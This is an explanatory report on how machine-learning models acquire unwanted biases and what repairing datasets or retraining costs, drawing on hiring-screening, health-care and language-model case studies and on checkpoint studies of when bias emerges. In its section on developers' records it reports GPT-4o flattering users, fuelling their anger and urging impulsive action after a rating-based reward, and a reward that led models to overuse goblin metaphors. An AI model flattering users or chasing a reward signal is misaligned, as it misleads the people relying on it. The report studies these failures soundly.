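# Removing Learned Bias from a Trained Model by Retraining or Redesigning Its Dataset

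## How training data produces bias and what a repair changes

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects records of past cases with their answers, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The finished model tends to reproduce whatever regularities the records contain, wanted or not. A learned bias is a systematic tendency that a model acquired from its data or training signals and that its developers, or the people it affects, do not want. Much of the research concerns social bias, which *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), following earlier work, defines as systematic patterns that reinforce social inequalities. Learned bias also includes other unwanted tendencies, such as a chatbot's overuse of a particular phrase. A dataset repair is any change to the training data meant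 to stop a model from learning such a tendency. It may remove, add, edit or relabel examples, or make some count for more than others (reweighting).

In statistics, a method is biased when its estimates miss the true value in a consistent direction, and a sample is biased when it does not match the population. A model can avoid both problems and still have a learned bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results with 5% women would have matched reality. Whether the results should match that share depends on whom they might harm, which better sampling cannot settle. Calling a group difference unwanted is therefore partly a value judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces such disputes to two worldviews.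 In one, the data reflect people's real qualities, and differences between groups are legitimate grounds for unequal outcomes. In the other, the groups are equal in the quality that matters, so a difference in the data points to a fault in society or in the measurement.

### One model, from data to decision

Suppose a delivery company gets more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it trains a model on 20,000 old ones. Each has features, which are the model's inputs (education, past jobs, languages, hobbies, postcode), and a label, which is the answer to learn (whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview). During training, a program runs the applications through the model, compares each score with the label, and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. After many passes, the model gives high scores to new applications that resemble the rejected ones. The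 company then picks a threshold, and the system flags every application that scores above it as unsuitable.

A recruiter may still review the flagged applications before anyone sends a refusal, but this protects applicants less than one might expect. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

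### Five ways bias gets in

The file may hold too few examples of some group. If only 600 of the 20,000 applications came from women, mistakes about women add little to the total error that training reduces, so the model may not learn well what a promising application from a woman looks like. The company needs more applications from women, or heavier weights on the ones it has. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector keeps missing women's smiles. The detector improves after she adds photographs of women until there are as many as of men. They add that a representative sample is not always enough, since a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up only 5% of such a sample.

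How much under-representation contributes to bias is less settled than is often assumed. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed increasing shares of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, then tested the models on unaltered data. They measured the share of actual positive cases, such as people who did earn over $50,000, that the model identified in each group. In most of the datasets, the gap between groups hardly changed, even when the disadvantaged group was entirely absent from training. It widened from 8 to 21 percentage points for women in an income dataset, and from 1 to 6 in a set of chest X-rays. Five of the seven datasets were tables of personal attributes, so the result may not carry over to faces or voices.

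Wrong or prejudiced labels do more damage, and extra data does not fix them. Suresh and Guttag's engineer has a colleague whose model predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave. It scores women low, and it still does after he copies her fix and gathers many more women's records. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, *s* is the sampling step, which selects the people in the dataset, and *t* is the measuring step, which turns the quality of interest (whether a candidate is qualified) into a recorded value (her rating). Collecting more data changes *s*, but every new record still passes through the same *t*. The repair has to change *t*, through fresh assessments or corrected labels. Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave US employment regulators a similar example in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. If an employer has always turned away graduates of women's colleges, a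 model trained on those decisions treats the refusals as correct judgments of who is good.

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately switched labels to measure how mislabelling affects bias. When they marked a fifth of the women who earned over $50,000 as earning less, the gap in the income data rose from 8 to 21 points, as much as when they removed women from the data. When they switched all of those labels, the gap reached 55 points. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels switched, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a slightly smaller gap than including it. Most of those differences were within the noise, but they suggest that adding badly labelled examples of a group can be worse than adding none.

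A model's target, the quantity it predicts, can be badly chosen even when every label is accurate. Suppose the delivery company distrusts its recruiters' old decisions and instead predicts who will still be with the firm after two years. Its personnel records are accurate, but if women leave sooner because the shifts clash with school hours, the model will give women lower scores because of the shifts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed a similar problem in American health care. Hospitals used a commercial program that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Removing the disparity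 would have raised the Black share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost figures needed no correction, so the repair is to predict something closer to medical need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for choosing among candidate targets such as total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions.

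Bias can also come from features that predict the answer for the wrong reason. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph. If the agency that sent the company its best drivers always used the same résumé template, the model learns to treat the template as a sign of quality and underrates good drivers whose résumés look different. The usual repair is to add, or give more weight to, examples that break this correlation, in this case weak applications that use the template and strong ones that don't. A proxy feature is an allowed input that carries information about a group attribute the model isn't given. For example, a women's football club listed under hobbies suggests the applicant's gender.

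Proxy features are harder to deal with because they can be relevant to the job. Barocas and Selbst cite Evolv, a firm that found the distance between home and work to be one of its best predictors of staff turnover. Evolv left distance out because racial segregation links where people live to their race. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars marked down résumés containing the word "women's". According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company made such terms neutral but had abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out the same discrimination occurring in other ways.

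A generative model's training signal can also reward the wrong thing. The largest training stage, pretraining, comes first and uses a broad corpus of text. Later stages steer the model with scores for its answers. These scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that is typically trained on people's ratings. If the delivery company switches to a language model that writes a short assessment of each applicant, and the raters favour assessments that sound decisive, the model will learn to sound decisive, even about unusual careers where doubt would be more honest. Because the fault is in the ratings, correcting the old applications would not help. The company has to change what the ratings reward and repeat the later stage.

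Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, offer suggestive evidence that training after the pretraining stage affects bias. They gave 14 language models pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced the White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of the Black-named applicants. The researchers suspect that changes in this later training reversed the gap, but this remains a hypothesis because they compared finished models, with only one from 2023, and could not observe the stages separately.

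### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Deleting the column that records sex or race fails to remove the bias because other features correlate with it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women send equally good applications, and prejudiced recruiters invite 400 of the men and 200 of the women. Suppose also that 300 of the women and 10 of the men list netball as a hobby, and that the recruiters ignore it. Then about 64 of the 310 netball players get an invitation, or 21%, against 536 of the other 1,690 applicants, or 32%. A model trained without the sex column can still reduce its error by scoring netball players lower. If netball is deleted too, training will use the next feature that differs between men and women.

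*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the deletion approach "fairness through unawareness" and judges it generally insufficient, because other inputs, such as geographic location, can reveal the deleted attribute. The health-care program was biased even though, as *AI pitfalls and what not to do* notes, its developers had left race out of the inputs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) notes that an anonymised résumé can still signal race through college affiliations, such as membership of the alumni network of a historically Black university.

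Details that each reveal little about a person can reveal much more in combination. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. The models guessed each applicant's gender and ethnicity, with 1 as a perfect score. Spoken languages alone revealed ethnicity. For gender, one model scored 0.47 when the résumé listed only languages, 0.77 once it included activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers had deliberately added stereotyped details, so real résumés would probably reveal less. The models also favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical.

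Removing every proxy feature often discards information relevant to the decision, according to a warning by Barocas and Selbst quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, seeks a compromise in lending. The length of a credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, so a lender might cap the recorded length. The oldest borrowers would then no longer stand out, and the feature would keep some of its predictive value. However, Sharma's method checks one feature at a time, and several features could each pass the check but together reveal a borrower's group.

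Correcting the labels may matter more. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, switching labels did the most harm in datasets whose other features predicted group membership very well, and no statistically significant harm in the two where they predicted it poorly. A proxy feature can transmit bias only if the labels are prejudiced or the groups differ in some other way.

### Before, during and after training

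Researchers usually sort repairs by when they happen. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a second model that predicts the applicant's group from the first model's outputs, and penalising the first model when those predictions are correct. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model; *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives a changed threshold as the example. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some in more than one category. Pre-processing requires access to the data and in-processing requires access to the model, while most post-processing needs only the outputs, according to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary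 Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023). Post-processing may therefore be the only option for a company that bought its screening tool from a vendor.

Full retraining, fine-tuning and patching differ in how much of a biased model they redo. Full retraining trains a new model from scratch on the repaired dataset, so nothing carries over from the old one. However, the developer has to repeat the whole training run, and the new model will learn any bias still in the data. Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. This takes far less compute but builds on everything the model has already learned. A patch leaves the model unchanged and alters something around it, such as the decision threshold or the instructions it receives.

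Of these options for language models, Trhlik and colleagues consider repairs made before pretraining the most stable, but also the most compute-intensive. They put one pretraining run of BERT, a small model by current standards, at more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. They also cite findings that fine-tuning repairs are brittle. Patches that subtract gender information from a model's internal representations take little compute, but more flexible tests can often still detect traces of that information.

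Patches also have practical limits. The delivery company could set a higher threshold for women so that its system flags fewer of them, but it would then need to know each applicant's sex and use it in the decision. Sharma points out that US antidiscrimination law treats using protected attributes to make decisions as a harm in itself, called disparate treatment. Tan and colleagues tried a gentler patch, asking their language models to explain each decision before making it. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the average gap between groups widened slightly.

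### Measuring a difference between groups

To know whether a repair worked, one has to count errors separately for each group. Suppose the delivery company runs its model on 1,500 new applications, and a careful panel then judges every applicant without seeing the model's output. A "positive" is an applicant the model flags as unsuitable, so a false positive is a suitable applicant it flags.

| | Men | Women |
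|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable and flagged (true positives, TP) | 450 | 40 |
| Unsuitable but passed (false negatives, FN) | 50 | 60 |
| Suitable but flagged (false positives, FP) | 100 | 60 |
| Suitable and passed (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 340 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |

These counts yield several measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 55% | 20% |
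| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 15% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 18% | 60% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | FP / all | 10% | 12% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 85% | 76% |

The share flagged counts all flags, right or wrong. The false positive rate is the proportion of suitable applicants who are wrongly flagged. The false discovery rate is the proportion of flagged applicants who are wrongly flagged. False positives as a share of the whole group give the proportion of all men or all women who are wrongly flagged. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any group. Here it is 76%, for women, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 82%.

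Women do better than men on share flagged and false positive rate, but worse on false discovery rate and false positives as a share of the group. The same model produces these conflicting results largely because half of the men were unsuitable, compared with only a fifth of the women. When groups differ in this way, it is generally mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to equalise all of these measures at once. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that applied the first four measures to Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, describes the choice among them as a matter of values and context. An employer that mainly fears losing good applicants would watch the false positive rate, while one whose recruiters must trust each flag would watch the false discovery rate. Every measure except the share flagged depends on the panel's view of who was suitable. If the panel shares the old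 recruiters' prejudices, the test will count the model's prejudiced decisions as correct.

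## Developers' records of what late discovery costs

If the delivery company discovers after a year of use that its screening model underrates women, it first has to find out why, which takes skilled people's time. Then it has to correct its records and train a new model, perhaps several times if the first repair fails. Each new model needs the same checks as the original, and until one passes, recruiters either go without the tool or keep using the faulty one. Women whom the model has already screened out have lost their chance at those jobs. If the company has meanwhile trained a second model on the first one's scores, the second has probably learned the bias as well.

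Developers seldom report the total cost of discovering bias late, although a figure exists for Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, discussed below. Their accounts do show which of these costs arose and how much depended on when someone noticed the bias.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that looked trivial. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when staff were checking the new model for verbal tics because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI did not find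 this especially alarming, and months passed before it found the cause.

Mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and this time the company investigated the source. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions the model received before the user's message, asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, which explained part of the difference. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause.

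The company turned to reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which scores, or rewards, steer the model's answers. Using Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, which were apparently an easy way to sound playful.

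This still did not explain the third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy setting, since the reward applied only within it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. That makes sense if the habit was spreading, because the model uses the same internal numbers to produce answers under every setting, so a change that training makes for one can show up in the others.

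OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in the training data. Answers that earned a high reward for playfulness sometimes mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention them more often. Some of the model's answers then went into the supervised fine-tuning data, the example answers that a model learns to imitate, and training on them strengthened the habit. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

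We have direct evidence of the reward's preference, but the evidence for the spread is weaker because anything else that encouraged mentions of creatures in general would also have raised both rates together. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward and counting its mentions of goblins would be a cleaner test, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a run.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This removed only the setting that produced most of the mentions. To stop future models from learning the habit, the company also took the faulty reward out of training and filtered examples with creature words from the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a public Nerdy setting.

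OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The habit remained in the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the goblin references.

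It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the repair to the training data worked, because OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or any later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card reporting the model's safety tests, shows that GPT-5.5 Instant was still in service in ChatGPT more than three months after the company had explained the goblins. Updated GPT-5.6 models replaced it on 6 August 2026, but Codex stayed on the July versions of GPT-5.6. A developer that finds a bias may therefore have to check and patch several versions at once.

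### Rolling back, giving up, or leaving the fault in

A developer can avoid most of these costs if it has a good earlier version to return to. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased it because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

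The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in wide use for only a few days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The company does not estimate how many of them acted on bad encouragement, and restoring the old model could not undo those conversations.

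OpenAI had a chance to avoid all this before the launch, when some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with everyone else's. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery. It decided to trust the users' positive reactions, which had the same weakness as the thumbs-up reward because people may like being flattered.

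OpenAI also lists the checks an update goes through before release, which gives an idea of what retesting involves. Staff run the update on test sets for mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experts spend hours talking to it. Safety tests check its answers to malicious users and to people asking about suicide or health, and the most advanced models are also tested for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The A/B test follows. A retrained model would presumably have to repeat much of this even if the repair had changed only a small part of its data. After the rollback, OpenAI added flattery to the list and promised to let personality problems block a launch, so every later update needs somewhat more testing because of one missed bias.

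The rollback also removed whatever was good in the update, and OpenAI still had to work out how to collect and weigh user feedback differently. Even so, rolling back was far easier than it would have been for the goblin references, which had been increasing since GPT-5.1. Reverting to a model from before they appeared would have meant giving up several generations of improvements.

Amazon had no good version of its hiring tool to return to. Dastin, whose 2018 report drew on five people familiar with the project, describes a team in Edinburgh that started in 2014 and grew to about a dozen. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015 the company knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Amazon edited out the effect of the word "women's", but this did not fix the problem,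 partly because the models had also learned to favour verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Computing was probably a minor expense for Amazon, since models of this kind are tiny next to GPT-4o. The obstacle was the data, which consisted of ten years of résumés, mostly from men, so retraining on them would have started from the same imbalance. Amazon continued the project for more than a year after it noticed the bias before abandoning it.

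The tool had other faults besides bias. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Amazon might well have dropped it anyway, so the case is poor evidence that a learned bias alone can end a project. It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The company kept a much reduced version for tasks such as deleting duplicate profiles, and one source said a new team would try again with a focus on diversity.

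A developer can also leave a known fault in place and document it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that they trained largely on web pages. Web pages often contain questions from the tests that researchers use to compare models, and a model that has seen the questions may do well from memory. The team therefore searched the data for overlaps and tried to delete them, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents, and some overlaps stayed in. They wrote that retraining was "not feasible" because of the cost.

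Instead, they estimated how much the overlap between the training data and the tests had affected the scores. On most tests it made very little difference. In LAMBADA, for example, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, a significant minority of the passages appeared to be in the training data, but the effect on the score was negligible. Where the overlap might have inflated a score, they withheld the result or marked it with an asterisk.

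This case is relevant because a developer knew its dataset was faulty and knew how to do better next time, but still judged a rerun too expensive. The fault did not involve social bias, or even an unwanted habit. It mainly affected how well people could measure the model, so an asterisk was a reasonable substitute for a rerun, though it would not help a job applicant whom a biased model had rejected.

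### How much of the budget a rerun would take

More recent figures suggest that the final run is a fairly small part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending on research computing. They defined a final run as all the training that went into a released model, including pretraining and later stages. The rest of the money went on experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

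| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from documents they published when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation each model needed, an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, and an assumed chip efficiency. These estimates have wide margins of error. Hailuo 02, a video model that makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run costs, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to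 around 12%, close to the other two.

A developer that retrains a model from scratch does not have to pay for all of its development again. Repeating every final training run behind OpenAI's 2024 releases would have raised the company's research computing bill by about a tenth. Most of the bill went to experiments that showed which methods worked, and those would not have needed repeating.

Final runs make up an even smaller share of all expenses. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI found that research computing took 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Combining these figures with Denain and Wu's shares puts final runs at roughly 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's, though the periods do not match exactly. Press reports of Anthropic's projections suggest that research computing accounted for about $4.1 billion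 of its $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025.

None of these figures measures bias repair, and they omit much of its cost. They cover a rerun only for a developer that already knows which repair will work. Otherwise the developer needs new experiments, which account for most of the spending in ordinary development. Diagnosis, relabelling and renewed testing also take staff time, which a computing budget does not include. A company that can afford a rerun may still have no chips free for it because its next model is already training on them.

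### How much it costs to look

Looking for biases can be cheap by comparison. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to search for biases that a language model does not mention when it explains its decisions. A second language model reads a small sample of, say, loan applications and proposes attributes that might sway the outcome, such as the applicant's religion or how formally the application is written. The program then produces two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that downplays or removes it, and gives both to the model being tested.

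The program measures how often the decision flips between the two versions, and in which direction. It reports a bias if the flips lean to one side by more than chance would explain and the model's stated reasons include the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. To save money, it starts with a few applications per attribute and stops early when the answer is clear or very unlikely to become clear. This cut the cost by about a third.

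The researchers applied the program to seven models and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. It found 52 biases for $5,043 in usage fees, or about $97 each. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. The researchers expect a newcomer using 1,000 applications to check 100 attributes to spend $80 to $200 on preparation and another $10 to $350 on each model tested. Their entire search cost about a hundred-thousandth of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024.

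The $97 excludes the researchers' time, and several of the 52 probe the same thing in different ways. For example, a preference for women could count once when the program changed pronouns and again when it changed first names. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not, so someone still has to judge which shifts are unwanted. The search identifies what sways a model but doesn't trace it to the training data, so a developer would have to pay for that diagnosis separately.

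The program can also miss biases. It detected 85% of those the researchers planted in a model through its instructions, but in that test it already had the right attribute to check. In normal use, it can find only what the second language model proposes. The goblins would have been hard to find, since few people would think to count creatures, and OpenAI got its first figures because one researcher happened to ask for them. Even then, the count alone did not reveal the cause. If the company had traced the cause in November, it might have been able to clean GPT-5.5's data before training began.

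### Trying repairs on small runs first

A developer that knows about a bias can still waste a lot of money on repairs that fail. Suppose a full training run costs 100 units and each candidate repair has a one-in-three chance of working. Testing each candidate with a full run would take three runs on average, at a cost of 300 units.

The developer could instead screen the candidates with small trial runs, on a smaller model or a smaller corpus. Suppose a trial costs 6, which is in line with a study of small language models discussed below, and one candidate in three passes. On average the developer runs three trials to get a pass, which cost 18, and then spends 100 on a full run with the repair that passed, for a total of 118. But a repair that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If a repair that has passed its trial has a chance *q* of working at full size, the developer must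 repeat the whole procedure 1/*q* times on average, so the expected cost is 118/*q*. This is less than 300 if *q* is greater than about 0.39.

| Chance that a passed repair works at full size (*q*) | Average cost with screening | Average cost without |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 118 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 148 | 300 |
| 0.60 | 197 | 300 |
| 0.39 | about 300 | 300 |
| 0.33 | 354 | 300 |

The trial in the bottom row is useless. One candidate in three would have worked anyway, so a pass adds no information, and the developer has wasted 54 on trials. A trial that costs 6% of a full run breaks even if it raises the chance of success by just 6 percentage points, which puts *q* at 1/3 + 6/100, or about 0.39. If the trial cost 40% of a full run, *q* would have to exceed 0.73.

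Better diagnosis also reduces what screening saves. If the developer understands the cause well enough that two in three candidates work, trying them at full size costs only 150 on average. Screening is then worthwhile only if *q* is above about 0.73, even when trials cost 6.

The calculation assumes that the developer has plenty of candidates and that each full run shows clearly whether the repair worked. If the developer had only two or three ideas, wrongly rejecting the good one after a small-model trial would matter a great deal. This can happen because small and large models sometimes respond to the same change in opposite ways. Brown and colleagues trained eight models on equal amounts of text, the largest of which, GPT-3, had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest. When they recast the LAMBADA passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and showed the models some solved examples,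 GPT-3's accuracy rose by 10%, while the smallest model's fell by almost 20%. They had changed the prompt and not the training data, but anyone who had tested the idea only on the smallest model would have rejected it.

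## Studies of when bias appears during training

OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblins. A developer that could spot a bias in a partly trained model could stop the run and repair the data before paying for the rest. Developers save checkpoints during training, and a few publish them, so outsiders can test the same model at many stages. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, most of them from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two openly published families of language models. They followed OLMo 2 from the start of pretraining through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

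### Scoring a half-trained model

Early checkpoints are hard to test because they can't reliably answer questions. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, or favoured one letter regardless of the question. BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that always picks "B" gets a bias score near zero and looks fair.

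They therefore relied on two older tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which don't require an answer. Both tests compare the probabilities a language model assigns to two sentences that differ by a few words. One pair in CrowS-Pairs is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The researchers divided the logarithm of each sentence's probability by the sentence's length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and 50% is supposed to be neutral. They used 1,677 pairs from a revised CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 from StereoSet.

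A model that chose at random would also score 50%. *StereoSet* (2020), which introduced the second test, therefore added a language modelling score. This is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, such as "The chess player was fox". An ideal model would score 100% on this and 50% on stereotypes.

### Most of the rise comes early

The table tracks OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Guessing scores about 50%.

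| Training step | Share of pretraining | CrowS-Pairs bias score | WinoGrande accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| 1,050,000 | 55% | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| After post-training | | 59.7% | 64.0% |

Yahia and colleagues found that bias rose mainly in the first 130,000 steps, or about 6.82% of pretraining, when 88% of the total increase in the bias score occurred. For the rest of training, the score stayed within about 3 points of that level, and each score has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points. The model's language ability kept improving long after its bias score levelled off. The larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, showed the same early rise and plateau.

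The 6.82% figure depends on the length of the run, so it may not apply to other models. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Pythia 1B was trained on only 300 billion. Pythia's score rose by 9.1 points in the first 8% of its run, and OLMo's by 8.8 points in the first 0.5%. Both models had been trained on between 21 and 23 billion tokens by then. The number of tokens is therefore probably a better guide to when to test than the percentage of the run completed.

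The untrained model's scores are a reason to doubt that 50% is neutral. Before training, OLMo 2 1B scored 20.7% on religion and 56.9% on gender, probably because of how the sentences divide into tokens. Pretraining raised the religion score by 22.5 points, to 43.2%, and the gender score by only 7.8 points, to 64.7%. Yet measured against 50%, the final scores would suggest a slight preference against stereotypes on religion and a clear bias on gender.

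### The link to word associations

Yahia and colleagues suspected that models pick up stereotypes in the same way as they pick up language in general, by learning which words tend to appear together. To check this, they used a standard measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u) and P(v) are how often each word appears in the corpus, and P(u, v) is how often they appear within 40 words of each other. One test pair describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict, and "diligent" half as often. Their PMI values with "Italy" are then 1 and −1, a difference of 2 in favour of the stereotype.

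The researchers calculated this difference for each pair, using samples of each model's training text. They then tested whether the model preferred the stereotyped sentence more often where the corpus favoured it more, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such correlation. From step 2,000, the correlation was statistically significant on both tests for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo, it rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training.

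If this explanation is right, it will be hard to stop a model from learning stereotypes without also affecting the other things it learns. But the evidence is only a correlation. A common stereotype will show up in a corpus in many ways besides neighbouring words, and the model might learn from any of them. Experiments that edit the corpus, discussed below, test the explanation more directly.

### Ten seeds and 25 corpora

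A developer that retrains a model also needs to know how much its bias would have changed without any change to the data. The random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. The models' final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. If a developer repairs its data, retrains once and sees the CrowS-Pairs score fall by three points, the drop could be due entirely to the new seed.

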